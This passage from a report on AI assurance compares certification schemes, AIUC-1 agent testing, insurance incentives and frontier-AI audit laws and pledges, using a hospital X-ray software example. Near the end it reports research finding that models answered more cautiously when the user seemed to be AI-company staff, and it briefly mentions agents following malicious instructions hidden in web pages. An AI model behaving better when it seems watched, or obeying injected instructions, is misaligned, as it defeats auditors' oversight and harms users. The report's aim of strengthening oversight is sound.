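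TRUSTe (2006) disputed these findings, which Edelman had circulated in draft. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. This may well be true, but a certifier can turn away one applicant in eight and still end up with a bad group if dishonest companies are keener to apply. A better argument would have been that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. But most users did not know that, and Edelman thinks they took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, though the comparison doesn't depend much on his judgement.

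BBBOnLine, a competitor, checked applicants in more detail. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that its certified sites were more trustworthy than average, because a group of average sites would do that well about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certification was associated with being less trustworthy, but this result was not statistically significant either. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

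Vendors had a reason to prefer the seal that was easier to get. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Shoppers paid extra for the seal without knowing what the certifier had checked.

### Common Criteria as a liability shield

Companies and governments should be harder to fool than shoppers because they can employ experts. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) describes how they fared with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products.

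In an earlier American scheme, the National Security Agency evaluated products for government buyers at the taxpayer's expense. This took two or three years, so the products were always out of date when they passed. European governments then let vendors choose and pay their own evaluators, as in Gujarat, and Common Criteria mostly kept that arrangement. Under the European scheme, vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or finish soonest. A laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but none did. Anderson adds that under Common Criteria, German evaluations are extremely demanding and cost perhaps three times as much as those in Hungary, where laboratories are more lenient.

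Vendors can also influence what the laboratory tests. The laboratory evaluates a product against a "protection profile", a list of requirements for products of that type, and companies write profiles around what they can easily do. They might have the start-up code evaluated and leave out most of the operating system. According to Anderson, a certified fax machine doesn't have to encrypt faxes, only to behave as people expect a fax machine to. The X-ray company could similarly get a certificate for fixed scanners only and put the logo on all its brochures.

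Buyers still wanted the certificates because, according to Anderson, they worked as a "liability shield", especially in government and in regulated industries such as banking. A manager has a defence if a certified product fails, but not if a better product without a certificate does. Spencer's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), which draws on more than 30 interviews with security professionals, evaluators, developers and policymakers, makes a similar point about "blame avoidance". Several interviewees described "gamed" evaluations.

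The hospital in the worked example pays for quality, so a stricter attestation is worth more to the best vendor. But if its purchasing manager mainly wants protection from blame, any certificate that other hospitals accept is enough, and no vendor has a reason to buy a stricter one.

The scheme was weak but expensive. Anderson estimates that a start-up selling devices that guard encryption keys would need several million euros and several years to get through it, which protects established companies from competition. He allows that it had some success with products such as smartcards, partly because a committee of European intelligence agencies kept evaluators honest for a while. This is one expert's scornful account, and unlike Edelman, he doesn't compare how often certified and uncertified products fail.

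### What assurance providers say

Interviews with safety engineers, such as the 19 in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, have focused more on how people judge a case than on what clients will pay for. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) comes closer to covering client demand, through interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training.

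Nearly all the interviewees thought that a more professional industry would increase confidence in AI, and most expected regulation and market demand to be the main forces behind it. Two said the market was better developed in regulated industries such as banking and health care. The interviewees agreed much less about who should certify assessors, and many suggested their own organisation. One admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart.

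Most of these interviewees sell assurance or training, so their optimism about demand is not strong evidence. One claimed that audited AI performs better but gave no data. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees have interests of their own, and they cite British regulators, who reported that demand for outside assurance has lagged behind supply.

### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked potential clients more directly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a method that an outside assessor could use on many kinds of AI system:

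1. The assessor identifies who leads, designs, builds, deploys and uses the system, and who is affected by it.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the work, from the decision to use AI to monitoring afterwards, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. The assessor rates both the process and the results at each stage on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
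4. The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. The first grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

They tried it on a document-tagging tool that a large company had already shut down, and on a system for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed 11 people in total. They also gave six experts in AI assurance or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought.

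The interviews uncovered problems that no test score would show. Managers had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An assessor who had asked the intended users at the start whether they wanted it could have saved the company the cost of building it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, so some knowledge had been lost.

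The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents that their second step requires. By their own scale, they seem to have had too little access to judge. They also used the first system, the document tool, to develop the rating scale, so the tool is a poor test of the scale. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

Kim and colleagues conclude that companies do not currently have enough incentive to undergo outside assurance, a finding that is more useful because it went against the researchers' hopes. One expert, a lawyer at a large carmaker, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, partly because internal teams know the business and the system better. A sample of six experts recruited through personal contacts can't show how common that view is, but it matches what the worked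 example predicts when attestation is expensive and clients don't penalise silence.

### Writing evidence into the purchase

A client can change those incentives when it buys. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) propose a way for Britain's intelligence and security agencies to do this, based on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The agency and its supplier would together fill in a "system card", which here means a form that the customer designs, unlike the cards AI companies publish with their models. It would cover what the system is for and whether that use is legal, who supplied each part, performance and security, ethical questions, and what needs checking again later. The completed card would serve as the assurance case.

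Besides the form, the agency needs guidance on what counts as good evidence, staff who can review it, and contract terms that require the supplier to be open. The contract matters most when a supplier is reluctant to share information, but Powell and Oswald note that suppliers often have the stronger position in negotiations. Powell and Oswald tested their proposal only on hypothetical cases and called for trials on real ones.

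A hospital could adapt the idea. Its contract for version 3.1 might include terms like these:

| Term | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|
| The contract states the 2% claim in full, with the version, types of scanner and confidence level | The company could later say that the figure was only marketing |
| The hospital approves the assessor, who sees the record of every test run | The company could pick a lenient assessor or report only its best run |
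| The assessor may tell the hospital what the company withheld and whether it affects the conclusion | A redaction could hide the result for portable scanners |
| The company gives notice of each update and provides new results for every type of scanner | Version 3.2 could do worse on fixed machines |
| The hospital may have a second assessor repeat a random sample of the results | Nobody would otherwise check the first assessor |
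| The company refunds part of the price if the software fails an agreed test at the hospital | A false claim would cost the company nothing |

The refund works as a warranty, which can itself be evidence because it costs a bad vendor more than a good one. Suppose the company must refund £100,000 if the software misses more than 14 of the hospital's next 400 urgent scans. If the software's true miss rate is 2%, the company has about a 1.6% chance of having to pay, so its expected cost is about £1,600. If the true rate is 5%, the chance is about 90% and the expected cost is about £90,000. A company that knows its software is bad will refuse the term or raise its price, so the hospital learns something about the software's quality before testing it.

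One hospital may be too small to demand all this, but a health service that buys for many hospitals could use the same terms with every supplier. This would also spread the cost of the assessment.

### Britain's replacement for pass or fail

Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then designed principles-based assurance, which Spencer describes as it stood in December 2023. The NCSC writes principles that state an outcome, for example that a product should protect against unauthorised export of information. NCSC-approved laboratories then examine the product and write a report in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation.

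The report concentrates on claims that the evidence does not support, rather than giving a pass or a fail, so that buyers can decide whether those gaps matter to them. Spencer includes an invented example, based on pilot reports, about a product for transferring files between secure networks. The product worked as expected, but an attacker could make it unavailable by sending too many messages, and it did not check incoming files for malware. A certificate would not have disclosed either problem. A buyer who read the report could ignore the second one if they had a separate malware scanner.

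For the X-ray software, this kind of report could state that the evidence supports the 2% claim for fixed scanners but not for portable ones. That is much more useful than a logo, but someone at the hospital has to read the report and take responsibility for the decision, which a buyer looking for protection from liability will not want to do.

The new scheme also has weak points. A laboratory could mark claims as unsupported so that the vendor pays for more tests. A vendor could commission several evaluations and show buyers only the best one, so Spencer recommends a central register of reports. In a pilot, one developer was unsure whether the evaluation covered the operating system its product ran on. At the end of 2023, the NCSC was still preparing to introduce the scheme widely, and Spencer could not yet report whether it helped buyers make better choices. He warned that vendors might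 stay away because they expected the scheme to be as short-lived as earlier ones.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Many business clients already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls for security and similar matters. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) has the usual parts, which are the auditor's report, a statement by METR's management, a description of the system, and the criteria. In safety-case terms, management makes the claim and the auditor attests to it. METR's report covers the design of its security controls on a single day, 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether controls worked over a period, so a client should check which type it has received.

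SOC 2 was not designed for software agents that act for a user and might follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for these agents. Schellman, an American audit firm, became its first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC retests the agent every quarter, which is an improvement on a yearly certificate because companies update agents often.

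The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out several conflicts of interest in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that AIUC's own team finds the gaps in an applicant's controls and helps to fix them, usually over four to eight weeks. This help is useful, but it means AIUC later tests work it advised on.

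Auditors of AIUC-1 also have to compete for customers, now that other firms such as Sensiba are entering the market. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the American accountants' institute (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, has given its peer reviewers guidance on the risks in such audits. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certificate with a quote from Schellman's chief executive praising the rigour of the testing. Appearing in a vendor's advertising will make it awkward for an assessor to criticise that vendor the next year.

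In November 2026, Schellman announced a single examination of cyber and AI risk, developed with the AICPA and AIUC. One examination should cost a vendor less than two, and clients who already read SOC 2 reports may be more likely to read the resulting report. A client that receives one should ask whether the examination includes the quarterly tests and whether it qualifies the vendor for insurance. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results in any case, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also advises clients to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

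### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

AIUC's founders respond to the charge of conflicting interests by saying that AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes losses. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get such a policy, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent passed 5,000 without a failure, the rule of three, under its usual assumptions, would put its failure rate against similar attacks at no more than 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

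The founders' argument is reasonable, but it depends on who pays the claims. In a hypothetical case, AIUC would earn £20,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent whose faults raise the yearly chance of a £1 million claim from 1% to 4%. The extra expected loss is £30,000, so AIUC should refuse if it bears all of that loss. But if it has passed half of the risk to other insurers at a fixed price, its share of the extra loss is £15,000, and it gains by approving the agent. A client should therefore ask how much of each claim the certifier pays.

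An insurer loses money only on harm that leads to a claim. If X-ray software misses a collapsed lung and everyone blames the radiologist, the software's insurer pays nothing. The insurer also never pays more than the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a very large accident from a catastrophe. Insurance therefore suits voice agents and hospital software better than it suits the worst risks of frontier AI.

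American insurers tried something similar in 1894, when they set up a joint laboratory because they were worried about fires from electric lights. It later became Underwriters Laboratories. Anderson thinks such a laboratory has fairly good incentives, because insurers bear much of the cost of fires and burglaries. But these laboratories also earn much of their income from testing fees. American ones also seem reluctant to withdraw approval from locks and safes when burglars find better methods, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

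### What a certificate earns an AI vendor

The evidence that clients reward AI certificates is mostly anecdotal. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues about a small company that went through a demanding certification because a multinational consulting firm asked it to, and could then work with many of that firm's competitors too. Attestation should pay when many clients accept one assessment, as in this example. But this is a single story from the client that requested the certification, and it doesn't include the certification's price or the value of the new contracts. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 is that buyers are asking for it, but gives no figures for prices, insurance premiums or sales.

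A website can measure the value of a seal by showing it to a random half of visitors and comparing sales, but a company that sells to 40 hospitals has too few customers for that. A health service could come close by recording which bidders in every tender had an attestation, what each one charged and who won, and then checking the software's miss rates a year later. This would show whether hospitals pay more for attested software and whether its miss rates justify a higher price.

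## Laws and pledges that call for outside assessment

A law can make a developer pay for an outside assessment even if no client rewards the developer for it. Illinois will require the largest developers of general-purpose AI to do so from 2028. Six companies have also each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

Five longer texts set out what developers must disclose and who may check it:

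- The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, came into force in January 2026.
- The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026.
- The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.
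- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from June 2026 by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

The American texts cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, so they exclude capable models trained with fewer. They concern catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. X-ray software that misses collapsed lungs harms patients one at a time, so it is far outside their scope and the hospital gets no rights from them. The hospital could still borrow from them for its contract, because they also address how to check evidence that most readers aren't allowed to see.

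| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer state claims? | Describes its approach to risk and summarises its assessments | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Must justify why the risks are acceptable | Describes its approach and reports its assessments |
| Who checks them? | No outside assessor required | No outside assessor required | An auditor the developer hires every year | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | A licensed organisation the developer hires, every six months |
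| What may the checker see? | Not specified | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Enough of the model to test it properly | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| What may the developer withhold as a trade secret? | Redacts it from public documents | Redacts it from public documents | Redacts it from public documents and the state's copy of the audit | Removes it from public summaries | Redacts it from public documents |
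| What does the public get? | A risk framework and a report on each model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A risk framework, a report on each model and combined audit findings |

### California and New York

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so the developer's statements need not be claims with a threshold. Under a similar rule, the X-ray company could truthfully write that it tests its software on several types of scanner and reviews the results before each release, even if the software missed one urgent scan in ten.

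The developer must also describe its approach to using third parties and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It seems that a developer can meet the second requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

New York's law is very similar. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This could encourage vague frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test every quarter.

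All three state laws let a developer remove text from a published document if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They require the developer to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years.

This covers the first two of METR's four tests, scope and justification, but not the other two. Nobody has to weigh the company's interest against the public's or disclose whether the missing text affects the conclusion. A reader of a California framework can learn, for example, that the company removed two paragraphs about training methods, but not whether an expert who read them would think the model more dangerous.

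The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that honestly overrates its safeguards has probably not broken this rule, so an outsider who can spot the mistake is still needed.

### Annual audits in Illinois

SB 315 adds that outsider. From January 2028, a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's signed report has to cover:

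- whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports;
- any material departures, with reasons and recommendations;
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority;
- the auditor's methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The audit concerns compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company fully followed a weak framework. In the X-ray case, this would be like confirming that the company tested 60 urgent portable scans, as planned, without asking whether 60 was enough. A good auditor might recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't require an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

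The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to check a calculation or defend a criticism months later.

The company then publishes a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report from the auditor. The state also gets the redacted version, and the Act allows redactions even when officials ask to see the report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider entitled to see all the evidence, so the choice of auditor is very important.

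The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists the same limits on fines for Illinois as for New York, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

### The European code

The EU code comes closest to asking for a safety case. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are much like defeaters identified in advance. METR found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 left one out.

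Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two main exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. The other is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions could become routine. The first depends on a "no worse than" claim, which is only as reliable as the evidence for the older model. The second gives a company little reason to search hard.

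### Licensed auditors in the federal draft

The House draft would create "independent verification organizations", which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license. The process would work like this:

1. An organisation applies with a plan of its tests and methods. The centre's director can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
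2. Each large developer hires a licensed organisation and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company may set narrow limits to protect trade secrets, but the organisation must describe any material limit in its report.
3. The organisation reports to the director every six months on whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough.
4. Within 30 days, the company tells the director what it will do about any problems. The organisation adds a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
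5. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the organisation must report this within seven days.

The third step goes well beyond Illinois, because the assessor has to judge the safety measures as well as the company's compliance. The standard is odd. Risk reduction is "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion of benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, since the expected loss is only $10 billion. Safety engineers normally set a limit on the risk itself, as Buhl and colleagues did in their top claim.

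Under the draft, the director could demand the full audit report and the material behind it, but the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get only periodic summaries of findings across companies. A client choosing between two models would learn more from a redacted Illinois report than from a summary that combines findings on both models.

The draft also includes one of the best features of the Gujarat trial. The director could order a second audit to reproduce the findings of the first, so an assessor would know that its work might be repeated. But the developer would still choose its own assessor, as the polluting plants did under the old system.

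Injured people could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Auditors need some protection because a single disaster could bankrupt any of them, and few would take the job without it. But this much protection leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or as much as $365 million over a year, which would be a much stronger deterrent than the state fines.

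If Congress passed the draft, these rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, enough time for four or five rounds of audits. During those years, states could not specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate what happens after release. It is unclear how much of the Illinois law would survive.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as controls on the models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

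It had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
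| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The pledge sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving a report two years later. A company could also keep it by commissioning a narrow audit that finds nothing. The companies must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree a price and a scope without knowing what the controls are supposed to achieve. The X-ray company would have the same problem if it hired an assessor before settling on its 2% claim.

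### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a critical gap in the accord because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' own work.

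These are sensible demands, but Schellman sells such audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Desai also warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they review, but praises a joint offering that includes AIUC-1, which has a similar conflict of interest.

The laws differ on Desai's questions. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will lead to another contract. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that sells services built on a company's model could audit that company.

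California has started to regulate auditors as well. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two new measures. SB 813 calls on a state agency to convene working groups on auditor standards. AB 1405 creates a register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A register helps clients find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't guarantee skill unless the state tests for it.

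Auditors disagree about what good auditing requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The federal draft would guarantee access to staff, while the Illinois law mentions only materials. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls having auditors work inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also fears that such auditors will make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company.

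These two worries are hard to address together, since an auditor who talks to staff often enough to understand the company will also get to know them. Rotating auditors, or having a second team repeat part of the audit, would probably help more than keeping auditors out of the building.

Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Few people outside the leading companies have that experience, so a strict independence rule could exclude many of the most competent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs.

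Even a competent and honest auditor may get unrepresentative results. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor who tests a model through a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

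### Fixed rules or flexible ones

Legal texts show who has a duty and when it starts, but not whether the duty makes any system safer. Illinois has not yet had its first audit. The closest precedent is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says this law appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave. The group also warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public.

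The effect of the newer laws will be hard to measure because the same few companies fall under all of them and there will be no similar unaudited group for comparison. The Illinois reports should at least show whether auditors find material departures. If every report finds none for several years, the audits may be too easy, just as pollution readings clustered below the limit were a warning in Gujarat.

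The argument for flexible rules is that nobody yet knows which tests work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. Ziosi and colleagues favour SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence while the government gains ways to check it. They also want California to expand its capacity for outside assessment, so they don't regard the present law as enough. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, a sign of how few experts in this field are independent of the companies.

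The cyber inability template supports the case for flexibility. If a 2024 law had required every developer to prove that its model could not help with serious hacking, developers of the leading models could no longer comply, and Congress or a state would have had to rewrite the rule within two years. Desai adds that an expensive process could shut out smaller companies.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against rules on auditors. Lawmakers can decide that an auditor must disclose what the company withheld, or that a company should not redact the state's copy of a report about itself, without knowing the best test for dangerous abilities. Leaving those points flexible mostly benefits the companies.

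The federal draft is an attempt to combine the two approaches. Auditors would propose their own methods, and the director would have to revoke a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The centre's staff would have to notice this in time, but overseeing auditors is only one of the 27 duties the draft gives the centre. Its total budget would be $100 million a year plus fees.
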